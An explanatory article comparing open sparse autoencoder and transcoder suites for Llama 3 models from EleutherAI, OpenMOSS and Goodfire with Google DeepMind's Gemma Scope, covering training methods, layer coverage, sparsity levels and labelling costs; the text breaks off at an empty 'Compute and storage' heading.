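# Public sparse autoencoder suites for Llama models compared with Gemma Scope

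## What sparse autoencoders and transcoders do, and how a suite of them is described

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few components from a large set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, train SAEs on language models in the hope that each component will have a meaning a person can name, such as a topic, a grammatical role or a tone. SAEs are a form of dictionary learning, which finds a large set of directions such that each activation is approximately a sum of a few of them. A transcoder is a related network that imitates one computing step of the model. EleutherAI, OpenMOSS and Goodfire have published trained sets of these networks for Meta's Llama 3 models, and Google DeepMind has published a suite called Gemma Scope for its own Gemma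 2.

### Neurons, features and superposition

Llama and Gemma are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector has 4,096 entries. Each layer contains an attention block, which carries information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each token separately. The MLP block expands the token's vector into a larger set of hidden units, called neurons, and compresses the result back to the original size. All these intermediate numbers are called activations. Researchers usually record them at the attention output, the MLP output, or the residual stream after the layer has added both outputs.

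An obvious way to find out what a model has learned is to collect the texts on which each neuron fires strongly and look for what they share. Sometimes they have one clear thing in common, but often the neuron fires on several unrelated things, and researchers call it polysemantic. A famous example, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

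For years the leading explanation has been the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They assume that a feature, roughly a property of the input that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any neuron. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, though the features then interfere, meaning that one active feature shifts the measured strengths of others away from zero. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, because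 two overlapping features then rarely occur together.

Their simplest experiment had five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When all the features were always present, the trained network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. In this arrangement, a feature of strength 1 produces a false reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each neighbour. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and then applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the false readings but also lowers the true feature's reading from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, describes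 this trade-off in general terms, with a nonlinear decoder suppressing small interference but also shrinking the real values.

Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that polysemantic neurons are poor evidence for it on their own, because they can also arise where features do not outnumber neurons. Recent work also suggests that neurons are less polysemantic than they seemed. Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, found that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer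 of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, but it adds the token "John" in both cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs provide.

These results concern the inside of the MLP block. They weaken the case for SAEs on the residual stream much less, because the residual stream has no neurons to analyze instead. As Elhage and colleagues explain, rotating all its axes and adjusting the weights to match would give exactly the same model, so there is no reason to expect any single entry to be meaningful. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, makes the same distinction and expects something like superposition only in the residual stream. In any case,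 researchers need some way to find the meaningful directions there, and in 2024, when the Llama and Gemma suites appeared, they usually used an SAE.

### The autoencoder and its three kinds of sparsity

An SAE takes in an activation x, a vector of n numbers, and has M hidden units, with M several times larger than n. Many papers call these units features. "Latent" is the safer word, and Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, adopt it to keep what an SAE has learned apart from whatever features the language model really has. The encoder computes how active each latent is, and the decoder turns those numbers back into an approximation x̂ of the original activation:

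f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df(x) + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and training sets all four. The function σ makes the latents' activations non-negative. Each column of D is one latent's direction, so x̂ is a sum of these directions weighted by the latents' activations. Training reduces the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² over billions of tokens. With so many latents, the SAE could easily reduce this error by using hundreds of them at a time, but the result would be no more readable than the original vector. The SAE therefore also needs some pressure to use only a few at a time.

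The first language-model SAEs used a ReLU for σ and added an L1 penalty to the error, equal to a constant λ times the sum of all the latents' activations. This penalty pushes weak latents to zero, but it also lowers the activations of strong ones, a bias known as shrinkage. For example, if a single latent with activation a has to reconstruct the number 3, minimising (3 − a)² + λa gives a = 3 − λ/2, which is always too small. An SAE could also reduce the penalty by making every activation tiny and every decoder column long, so most training recipes hold the columns at length 1.

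*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) brought TopK to language models. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations for each token, setting the rest to zero, so the person training the SAE chooses the sparsity in advance. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent its own threshold, leaving activations above it unchanged and setting those below it to zero. The penalty depends on how many latents are active, not on how large their activations are, which avoids shrinkage. A tiny change in a threshold doesn't change this count, so ordinary gradient training gets no signal from it. The paper therefore uses straight-through estimators, which substitute a smoothed gradient for the missing one.

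For example, suppose an SAE with no constant terms has three latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Given the activation x = (3, 1), its encoder assigns these latents the activations 2.9, 0.8 and 0.2.

| Rule | Latents kept | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU alone | 3 | (3.02, 0.96) | 0.002 |
| Threshold of 0.5 for every latent | 2 | (2.9, 0.8) | 0.05 |
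| TopK with K = 1 | 1 | (2.9, 0) | 1.01 |

Dropping the weakest latent adds almost no error. Dropping the second one loses most of the vertical part of x, and the error rises twentyfold. Under K = 1, the second latent, whose activation is still 0.8, is set to zero only because the first is larger. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) gives this dependence as a reason for converting its TopK SAEs to a threshold after training. A threshold also lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, whereas TopK keeps the same number for a comma as for a technical term.

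None of these losses rewards latents for having a clear meaning, so researchers label the latents after training. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to collect the passages on which a latent is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. Once a latent has a label, a researcher can also try steering, which means raising or lowering the latent's activation, decoding, and putting the altered vector back into the model to see how its text changes.

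### The transcoder

An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. Its equations are the same as an SAE's, except that the error is measured against the MLP's output.

The change matters for tracing a computation. An SAE on the MLP output shows which latents are active after the block has run, but not how the block produced them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* why it is hard to trace these latents back through the block's neurons. A typical SAE latent combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit (the part of the model's computation responsible for some behaviour) either becomes too large to follow or holds only for the one input under study. A transcoder replaces the whole block with a wider layer in which few units are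 active. The connection between a latent in one layer and a latent in a later one then splits into a part fixed by the weights, which is the same for every text, and a part that depends on the text. On models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

### What the description of a suite covers

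A suite is a set of SAEs or transcoders trained by one recipe across several layers, sites or widths. Three measurements recur in descriptions of suites. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means fewer latents to examine. Delta loss is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. Variance explained is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures, though papers define it differently. Delta loss is the closest of the three to measuring what the model uses, but it does not compare well across sites. Lieberum and colleagues found it consistently higher on the residual stream than on attention or MLP outputs. They attribute this to each block adding only a small part of the stream, so that even a large error in a block's output is a small error in what later layers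 receive.

Lowering L0 makes reconstruction worse, so the best setting depends on the use. Someone labelling latents by hand may accept a rough reconstruction to get a shorter list of active latents, but someone who splices reconstructions into many layers at once needs more accurate ones because the errors add up. A good suite therefore offers several sparsity levels at each site, and a fair comparison between two suites needs SAEs of similar L0.

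At a given L0, a wider SAE (one with more latents) reconstructs better, but its extra latents do not always stand for new features. In feature splitting, one latent in a narrow SAE becomes several more specialised latents in a wider one. For example, a general latent for "bank" might split into one for investment banks and another for river banks. Whether this helps depends on the task, and researchers need versions of the same SAE at several widths to find out.

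The layers and sites a suite covers determine which questions researchers can use it to study. A single SAE in the middle of the residual stream is enough for steering or cataloguing concepts, but not for identifying which blocks wrote information into the stream, or in what order. That requires SAEs on the attention and MLP outputs of every layer involved in the computation. Lieberum and colleagues note that earlier work on modern models had mostly covered the residual stream at a single layer.

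The last item is the version of the language model. A base model has only been pretrained on raw text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions and chat. Behaviour such as refusing a harmful request is mainly of interest in the tuned model. SAEs trained on a base model work fairly well on its tuned version. On text written by the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base model raised the prediction loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the tuned model. The base-model SAEs did less well on reconstruction error, and they suspect that tuning adds some chat-specific features with little influence on the next token. Safety researchers may want exactly those features, so SAEs trained on the tuned model are still useful.

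A suite that covers every combination of 30 layers, three sites, two widths and five sparsity levels needs 900 separate SAEs. Each SAE is simple, but training it takes a large volume of activations. According to Lieberum and colleagues, the activations from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, over 8 billion tokens, fill about 100 tebibytes of disk. Most academic groups would therefore download a full suite rather than train one. Older tools, such as probes (small classifiers trained on activations) and steering vectors (directions added to an activation to change behaviour), need far fewer resources.

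Besides cost, another reason is probably that groups that each train their own SAEs cannot easily check one another's findings latent by latent. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their latents. They hoped that open suites would become a "common language" for the field.

If researchers mostly work with what they can download, a suite may draw them to the model it was made for. The question here is whether Gemma Scope drew dictionary-learning research to Gemma 2 in this way, even though Llama had suites of its own. If it did, the reason might be its coverage, the quality of its SAEs or the software around it, but each of these has to be weighed against the appeal of Gemma 2 itself as a model to study.

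## The Llama releases from EleutherAI, OpenMOSS and Goodfire

Between July 2024 and January 2025, EleutherAI, OpenMOSS and Goodfire published SAEs for Llama 3 models. Only OpenMOSS produced a full suite, covering every layer and several sites at two widths. EleutherAI released four sets of very different sizes, and Goodfire released one SAE for each of two models. All three groups number layers from 0, so the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama models run from 0 to 31.

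### EleutherAI's four sets

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, put its SAEs on Hugging Face. Each set's name gives the SAE width as a multiple of the activation size. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B both have activations of 4,096 entries, so a 32x SAE has 131,072 latents and a 64x SAE has 262,144.

The first set, EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x* (2024), covers the residual stream of Llama 3 8B layer by layer. EleutherAI trained it on RedPajama, an open text dataset modelled on the first Llama's training data. On 9 July 2024 the group corrected an off-by-one error in the layer names, so anyone who downloaded the files before then may have studied a neighbouring layer by mistake.

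Three days later EleutherAI uploaded a second version, *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2* (2024). Its training text was a sample of about 8.5 billion tokens from the newer RedPajama v2. The files cover the embeddings (the token vectors before the first layer), the fifteen odd-numbered layers from 1 to 29, and layer 24. Only the SAE for layer 24 had finished training on the full sample. The other sixteen were early snapshots of an unfinished run, the latest from step 7,000. EleutherAI promised to update them as the run went on, but it last changed the repository on 16 July and was still offering the same files ten months later. Comparing layers within this set is risky because layer 24 had more training than layers 23 and 25.

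After Meta released Llama 3.1 in late July 2024, EleutherAI trained two more sets on the 8B base model, using the same sample of text. The description of the first, *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x*, lists no layers, but the set contains only two SAEs, for the MLP outputs of layers 23 and 29. The settings for layer 29 fix K at 128 and hold the decoder columns at length 1. The last set, *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*, is twice as wide and covers the residual stream as well as the MLP output, again only at layers 23 and 29.

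Together, the two Llama 3.1 sets contain six SAEs and about 1.3 million latents. Researchers can use them to catalogue what the model represents in its later layers, but the sets include no SAEs for the first 23 layers or for attention outputs.

### MultiTopK and training without stored activations

The 64x set also has a different training loss, MultiTopK, which EleutherAI took from Gao and colleagues. An ordinary TopK SAE learns to work with one value of K. On each token, the latents that rank below the K strongest add nothing to the reconstruction, so training does not correct their activations there. Someone who later raises K brings in numbers that the decoder never learned to use. MultiTopK computes the reconstruction error twice for each token, once from the K strongest latents and once from the 4K strongest, and gives the second error a smaller weight:

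loss = ‖x − x̂(K)‖² + ⅛ ‖x − x̂(4K)‖²

With K = 50, for example, the SAE must reconstruct the activation from 50 latents and also from 200. Gao and colleagues found that a plain TopK SAE works with any number of active latents up to the K it was trained with, and that one trained with MultiTopK also works with more. Users can therefore choose the sparsity of the 64x SAEs after downloading them.

EleutherAI trained its SAEs with a library now called sparsify, which it describes in *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*. Sparsify computes the language model's activations during SAE training instead of saving them to disk beforehand, as many SAE libraries do. At two bytes per number, storing the activations from one site in Llama 3.1 8B over 8.5 billion tokens would take about 70 terabytes, and the seventeen sites of the v2 set would take more than a petabyte.

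However, every new run has to put the text through the language model again, which makes it slow to try different settings. The design is therefore better suited to training SAEs at many layers with one recipe than to carefully tuning a single SAE. EleutherAI gives an example command that trains an SAE for every second layer of Llama 3 8B on eight GPUs, using at most 48 GB of memory on each. The library supports TopK and has no L1 option because its developers believe TopK consistently gives a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy.

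The example code in the documentation pairs SAEs with the wrong layers when used with the v2 set. It matches them by their order in the list, which works when the set has one SAE for the embeddings and one for every layer. Because v2 lacks some of these SAEs, the SAE for layer 3 would receive the activations of layer 1.

### What EleutherAI wanted the SAEs for

EleutherAI used the Llama 3.1 SAEs mainly for research on automated interpretation. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe this work in detail in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama v2 through the model and recorded where each latent was active. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct then labelled each latent from 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked.

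These labels may be wrong, so the paper also introduces ways to test them that take little compute. In detection, a language model is given the label and a mix of passages, and picks out the ones that activate the latent. Fuzzing tests the label on individual tokens. The model is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. A label that names the right words but misses their context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so the two tests together are more informative than either alone.

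The choice of passages also affects the labels. When Paulo and colleagues showed the labelling model only the passages with the strongest activations, it wrote precise labels that often failed to cover weaker activations. When they showed it passages from the whole range of activations, its labels covered more but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

Testing labels costs far more than generating them, which explains why a group would want cheap tests. The paper gives a price of about $200 for labelling a million latents, so labelling all 1.05 million latents in the four SAEs of the 64x set would cost only a little more. At the paper's prices, testing those labels with Llama 70B as the judge would cost roughly $6,000 for detection and $7,000 for fuzzing. The older method, in which a model predicts the latent's activation token by token, would cost close to $200,000.

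Paulo and colleagues released labels for the 262,144-latent Llama SAEs on both the residual stream and the MLP output. Although the group had trained its own Llama SAEs, it also released labels for several SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and chose Gemma for its intervention experiments, which test whether a label predicts what happens when a latent's activation is increased.

### OpenMOSS's Llama Scope

Llama Scope comes from OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University in Shanghai, and was described by He et al. in October 2024. For each of the 32 layers of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, it has sparse autoencoders for the residual stream after the layer, the attention output and the MLP output, plus a transcoder for the MLP block. Each comes in a narrow version with 32,768 latents and a wide one with 131,072. The suite has 256 networks, 64 of them transcoders, and about 21 million latents in total,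 sixteen times as many as EleutherAI's two sets for the same model. Short codes in the file names identify the contents. In OpenMOSS's *Llama3_1-8B-Base-LXTC-32x*, for example, L1TC-32x is the wide transcoder for layer 1.

Llama Scope was trained on SlimPajama, a cleaned and deduplicated version of RedPajama, in passages of 1,024 tokens, according to *4-llamascope-res-32k*, a page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B* page dates both Llama Scope and EleutherAI's MultiTopK set to July 2024, but this is probably the date of the model, since Meta released Llama 3.1 that month. Judging by upload times on Hugging Face, EleutherAI's set dates from about September, a month before the Llama Scope paper.

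Llama Scope changes TopK in three ways. First, it multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its decoder column before ranking, whereas ordinary TopK ranks by activation alone. The length matters because it also affects how much a latent contributes to the reconstruction. For example, a latent with an activation of 2 and a column of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 1, while one with an activation of 1.5 and a column of length 1 adds a vector of length 1.5. With K = 1, ordinary TopK would keep the first latent, but Llama Scope would keep the second. EleutherAI's SAEs do not need this correction because all their columns have length 1, while OpenMOSS let the lengths vary.

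The second change, K-annealing, affects the early part of training. Under TopK, a latent outside the top K on a token gets no training signal from that token. With a small K and 131,072 latents, some may start out so poorly placed that they never enter the top K and never improve. Researchers call these latents dead, and they add width without describing anything. Llama Scope starts with a much larger K and lowers it step by step to its final value, which gives more latents a chance to be trained early on. EleutherAI's library now has a similar schedule as an experimental option.

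After training, OpenMOSS replaces the ranking with a JumpReLU threshold. All latents in an SAE share one threshold, which is about 0.17 in the wide residual-stream SAE at layer 7. Users of this SAE also have to rescale the activations as OpenMOSS did, according to their average length in the training data (about 5.9 at this layer), or the threshold will be far too high or too low.

With a threshold, a user can compute a single latent from one row of the encoder, without ranking all 131,072. But the decoder was trained to reconstruct activations from exactly K active latents, and on some tokens many more or many fewer will pass the threshold.

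Llama Scope has 256 networks, one for each combination of 32 layers, four positions and two widths, so each combination comes at only one sparsity level. A researcher who wants a shorter list of latents can raise the threshold by hand, but OpenMOSS did not train sparser versions. It also trained the suite only on the base model.

OpenMOSS later added SAEs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope R1* lists a residual-stream SAE with about 32,000 latents at layer 15. These SAEs let researchers study the internals of a Llama model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers.

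### Goodfire's preview of September 2024

Goodfire, an interpretability company, wanted SAEs that would let people change how a chat model behaves. Its first was for Llama 3 8B Instruct and read the residual stream at layer 19. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from 25 September 2024, presents a chat interface in which users could turn the SAE's latents up or down while talking to the model.

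Goodfire used a ReLU with an L1 penalty, the older method that EleutherAI had rejected. TopK and JumpReLU were already available and did better on some measures. However, Goodfire was concerned that both seemed to produce some latents that activate on a very large share of tokens, and it did not want to delay its first release to investigate the problem.

The L1 penalty does little to encourage merging near-identical latents, because two with an activation of ½ each incur the same penalty as one with an activation of 1. Goodfire often found such "echo" features. Raising one was usually enough to bring out a behaviour, but suppressing the behaviour often required lowering several at once. Goodfire suspects that the rest of the model may compensate for the loss of a single latent.

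Goodfire thought harder about the training text than about the sparsity method, and chose LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real conversations between people and chatbots. SAEs trained on web text or on the base model also had interesting latents, but these did not transfer as well to chat. Goodfire guesses that many of the latents that control a chat model's behaviour, such as its style of reply, are active on the special tokens that mark the structure of a conversation. Web text does not contain these tokens.

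Mixing chat with web text gave a wider range of latents, but more of them were dead or very rarely active. Many were easy to interpret but seemed poor targets for steering. Goodfire conjectures that a latent becomes readable before it becomes accurate enough to steer with, and that a mixed dataset of the same size has too few examples for each latent to become that accurate. Goodfire calls its judgement of these latents a qualitative impression and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence about training text in general.

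Steering also puts different demands on an SAE than analysis does. When a user changes a latent, Goodfire does not simply replace the model's activation with the SAE's output. It first works out the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, ε = x − x̂, and adds it back unchanged:

new activation = D f̃ + c + ε

Here f̃ is the list of latent activations after the user's change. If the user changes nothing, the result is exactly the original activation, even if the SAE reconstructs it poorly. An SAE can therefore miss much of what the model represents and still be useful for steering, provided its latents give good control over the model's behavior.

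### One SAE each for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B

Goodfire lists only two Llama SAEs on its Hugging Face page, one for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and one for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. It never offered the Llama 3 8B SAE for download. On 23 December, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) announced in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that the 70B SAE was available, but only through Goodfire's hosted service. Goodfire's launch post for the service promised to open-source the SAEs "in the upcoming weeks". Goodfire released the downloadable files on 10 January 2025, with *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, and last updated both repositories a day later. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* instead gives February 2025 for the 70B SAE, which is probably when the website added it.

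Goodfire's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19* covers layer 19 and has an L0 of 91, and its *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* covers layer 50 of 80 and has an L0 of 121. Goodfire trained both on activations from the instruction-tuned models, using LMSYS-Chat-1M. McGrath and colleagues call the method broadly consistent with the one for the preview, which suggests that these SAEs also use a ReLU with an L1 penalty.

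Goodfire doesn't state the number of training tokens or the width in its descriptions of the two SAEs, but the width of the larger one can be calculated from the size of its file. Activations in Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 entries, so each latent needs 8,192 numbers in the encoder and as many in the decoder. At four bytes each, that is 65,536 bytes per latent. Goodfire's file is 4.3 gigabytes, which matches a width of 65,536 latents. This is only eight times the size of the activation, the same ratio as in the narrow version of Llama Scope.

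Goodfire probably chose a small width deliberately. McGrath and colleagues found that steering works better with SAEs that are narrower and sparser than usual and come from around the middle of the model. They expect that classifying text with latents would work better with wider SAEs, from early or late layers depending on the task. They see the two uses as in tension, and Goodfire built its SAEs for steering.

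A Goodfire demonstration shows how hard it is to tell whether steering has worked. Goodfire asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while increasing the strength of a latent for pirate speech, and had Claude score the answers for coherence and pirate style. At a strength of 0.5 the style changed completely, and at 0.6 most of the facts were still right. At 1.0 many were wrong, and some of the galaxy's measurements were in nautical units. At 1.4 every factual claim was false, but the score stayed high because Goodfire had not asked Claude to check the facts.

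### The latents that Goodfire removed

McGrath and colleagues report that Goodfire removed about 30% of the latents from its Llama 3.1 8B SAE and 3.5% from its Llama 3.3 70B SAE before releasing the SAEs. If the 70B SAE originally had 65,536 latents, 3.5% would be about 2,300. Most of the harmful latents involved graphic descriptions of crimes, which the SAEs had learned from the chat data.

Both percentages include dead latents, which Goodfire removed at the same time without saying how many there were. They therefore don't show that nearly a third of the 8B SAE dealt with harmful content. More dead latents in that SAE would be enough to explain the gap between the two figures.

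The removal still limits safety research. If a researcher searches the 8B SAE for a latent about violent crime and finds none, the SAE may never have learned one, or Goodfire may have deleted it. Reconstruction is also likely to be worse on texts where the missing latents would have been active. Goodfire offers the full versions to safety researchers who ask. It argues that publishing SAEs for these models does not meaningfully raise the risk of, for example, biological weapons, because the models are not capable enough. Its reason for removing latents was therefore the content itself.

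### Three purposes and no common recipe

EleutherAI used a few very wide SAEs to get the large numbers of latents it needed to test labelling methods. OpenMOSS covered one model as completely as it could so that other researchers would not have to train their own SAEs. Goodfire was building a product for steering chat models and needed one good SAE for each.

| Release | Model | Sites and layers | Latents per SAE | Sparsity | Training text |
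|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI 32x | Llama 3 8B | Residual stream, by layer | 131,072 | TopK | RedPajama |
| EleutherAI 32x v2 | Llama 3 8B | Embeddings; residual stream at odd layers 1–29 and layer 24 | 131,072 | TopK | RedPajama v2 |
| EleutherAI 32x | Llama 3.1 8B | MLP output at layers 23 and 29 | 131,072 | TopK, K = 128 | RedPajama v2 |
| EleutherAI 64x | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream and MLP output at layers 23 and 29 | 262,144 | MultiTopK | RedPajama v2 |
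| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output and transcoder at all 32 layers | 32,768 and 131,072 | TopK, then one threshold | SlimPajama |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Residual stream at layer 19 | Not stated | Probably L1 penalty | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Residual stream at layer 50 | 65,536, from the file size | Probably L1 penalty | LMSYS-Chat-1M |

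These differences make it hard to combine the releases. For example, a researcher who followed a concept from the early layers of Llama Scope to Goodfire's SAE at layer 19 would also move from a base model to an instruction-tuned one, from web text to chat, and from one sparsity method to another. If the concept looked different at layer 19, any of these changes could be the cause. EleutherAI's Llama 3.1 SAEs and Goodfire's have no layer in common.

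EleutherAI's 32x set and the wide version of Llama Scope are the closest match. Both include SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on the MLP outputs of layers 23 and 29 of the same base model, but the SAEs differ in training text, treatment of the decoder columns and final sparsity rule.

Llama Scope, available from October 2024, was therefore the only consistent set of SAEs for studying Llama across layers and sites. Before then, none of the three groups had released an SAE for Llama's attention outputs, and EleutherAI had covered the MLP at just two layers. The instruction-tuned models never had SAEs for more than one layer each.

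## What Gemma Scope contains and what it cost to train

Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024, two to three months before OpenMOSS published Llama Scope. The suite covers the residual stream, attention output and MLP output at every layer of the Gemma 2 base models with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. It also includes smaller sets of autoencoders for the 27-billion-parameter base model and the instruction-tuned 9B model.

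### Layers and sites

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and Gemma 2 9B has 42. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs of two widths at all three sites in each layer: 16K and 65K latents for the 2B model, and 16K and 131K for the 9B model. (All widths are powers of two, so 16K stands for 16,384 and 1M for 1,048,576.) That is 156 SAEs for the smaller model and 252 for the larger. Another 14 SAEs of other widths, at selected layers, bring the total to 422, which DeepMind announced as "more than 400". Together the SAEs have about 33 million latents, compared with 21 million in Llama Scope, but DeepMind expects many of them to overlap.

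An attention block has several heads that work in parallel, and a final matrix mixes their outputs before the block adds them to the residual stream. DeepMind trained the attention SAEs on the heads' concatenated outputs, before this mixing. Each latent's direction therefore splits into one part per head, so a researcher can see which heads contribute to it. DeepMind trained the MLP SAEs on the MLP output after a normalisation step that Gemma 2 applies at the end of each block, so these SAEs reconstruct exactly what the block adds to the stream.

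Gemma Scope covers much less of the other two models. The 27B model has SAEs of width 131K on the residual stream at layers 10, 22 and 34 of its 46 layers. The instruction-tuned 9B model has SAEs of widths 16K and 131K on the residual stream at layers 9, 20 and 31. In both models, these layers are roughly a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through. Google DeepMind did not cover every layer of a 27B model until *Gemma Scope 2*, which does so for the Gemma 3 models.

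Lieberum and colleagues trained the SAEs for the instruction-tuned model on the same kind of web documents they had used for the base models, not on conversations. They put the marker that opens a user's turn before each document and the marker that opens the model's reply after it, so the training text included the reply marker but no replies. Anyone looking for latents about how the model answers therefore has reason to prefer SAEs trained on real chats, such as Goodfire's.

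The suite also includes one set of transcoders, for the MLP blocks of the 2B model.

In the November 2024 version of their paper, Lieberum and colleagues describe Gemma Scope as the first release to cover all layers and sublayers of a recent, capable model. Earlier releases had covered every layer and site of only one model, GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019 and has about 120 million parameters. For newer models, other groups had released SAEs at a few layers, such as three layers of Mistral 7B. The paper lists EleutherAI's first Llama 3.1 set as residual stream SAEs, although the set's files are for the MLP output. The claim that Gemma Scope was first is true in either case.

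### From 400 SAEs to more than 2,000

The figure of 422 is the number of distinct combinations of model, layer, site and width. For each combination, DeepMind trained several SAEs with different values of λ, the weight of the sparsity penalty, and released them all. In total, Gemma Scope has over 2,000 SAEs, or about five per combination.

In Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the repository for the residual stream of the 2B model, the 16K SAE for layer 2 comes in versions with an L0 of 13, 24, 53, 141 and 304. The repository also has a folder for an L0 of 142, which is probably a duplicate of the 141 version, since Google warns on the model card that labelling errors have made some SAEs appear twice. The 1M SAE for layer 12 comes in six versions, with an L0 between 19 and 207.

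These versions let a researcher check whether a finding depends on the sparsity setting. Suppose someone finds a latent for legal language in the SAE with an L0 of 53. If the SAEs with L0s of 13 and 304 have a similar latent, the result is fairly robust. If only the one with 304 does, the concept may contribute too little to the reconstruction to be represented when few latents are active. Llama Scope has one sparsity level per combination, so its users cannot check this without training more SAEs.

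For people who don't want to choose an SAE, Google marks the one with an L0 closest to 100 as the default. At layer 2, the default has an L0 of 141. The defaults for two layers can therefore differ in sparsity, so researchers who compare them should check their L0 values first.

Using the same range of λ across the suite required some preparation, because the size of the activations varies by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. The error term grows with the square of that size, while the penalty only counts active latents, so a λ that suits one layer could be far too weak at another. Lieberum and colleagues divided the activations at each site by a constant C that brought their average squared length to 1. In the notation used above for the encoder and decoder, the SAE during training was

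f = σ(E(x/C − c) + b)

x̂ = C(Df + c)

After training, Google DeepMind built the scaling constant C into each SAE by replacing b with C(b − Ec), c with Cc and each threshold θ with Cθ. Every latent's activation then becomes C times larger, the same latents pass their thresholds, and the reconstruction stays the same. Users can put raw activations into a Gemma Scope SAE, whereas Llama Scope users must do the rescaling themselves.

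### Widths from 16K to 1M

At layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, DeepMind trained residual-stream SAEs at six widths, doubling from 16K to 524K, with matching values of λ. It called these the feature-splitting suite. It also trained SAEs of width 1M at these layers and at two others in each model, but with a different range of λ, so they are not part of the matched series.

The series is meant for studying what an SAE does with extra latents. A wider SAE might find features that the narrower one missed, only split features the narrower one had, or learn combinations of features. Suppose a text often mentions red cars. An SAE with one latent for "red" and one for "car" incurs a penalty of 2λ at each mention. A wider SAE can use a spare latent for "red car" and reconstruct the activation equally well for a penalty of λ. The combined latent lowers the training loss even if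 the language model represents the two concepts separately. Lieberum and colleagues consider it plausible that SAEs learn such combinations, and say it is unclear whether this would make the SAEs more or less useful.

With six widths, a researcher can follow one latent through five doublings and see whether the latents it splits into keep getting narrower or settle into a stable set. Two widths are enough to show that a latent has split, but not whether it keeps splitting. The researcher can also measure how much of the 16K SAE's reconstruction error each doubling removes.

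The series has two weaknesses as an experiment. DeepMind trained the 16K SAEs on 4 billion tokens and the other five widths on 8 billion, so the step from 16K to the next width changes both the width and the amount of training. The published list also has no repeat runs from different random starting points. Since two SAEs trained on the same data can share fewer than half their latents, some of the differences between neighbouring widths may not be due to width.

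### Compute and storage

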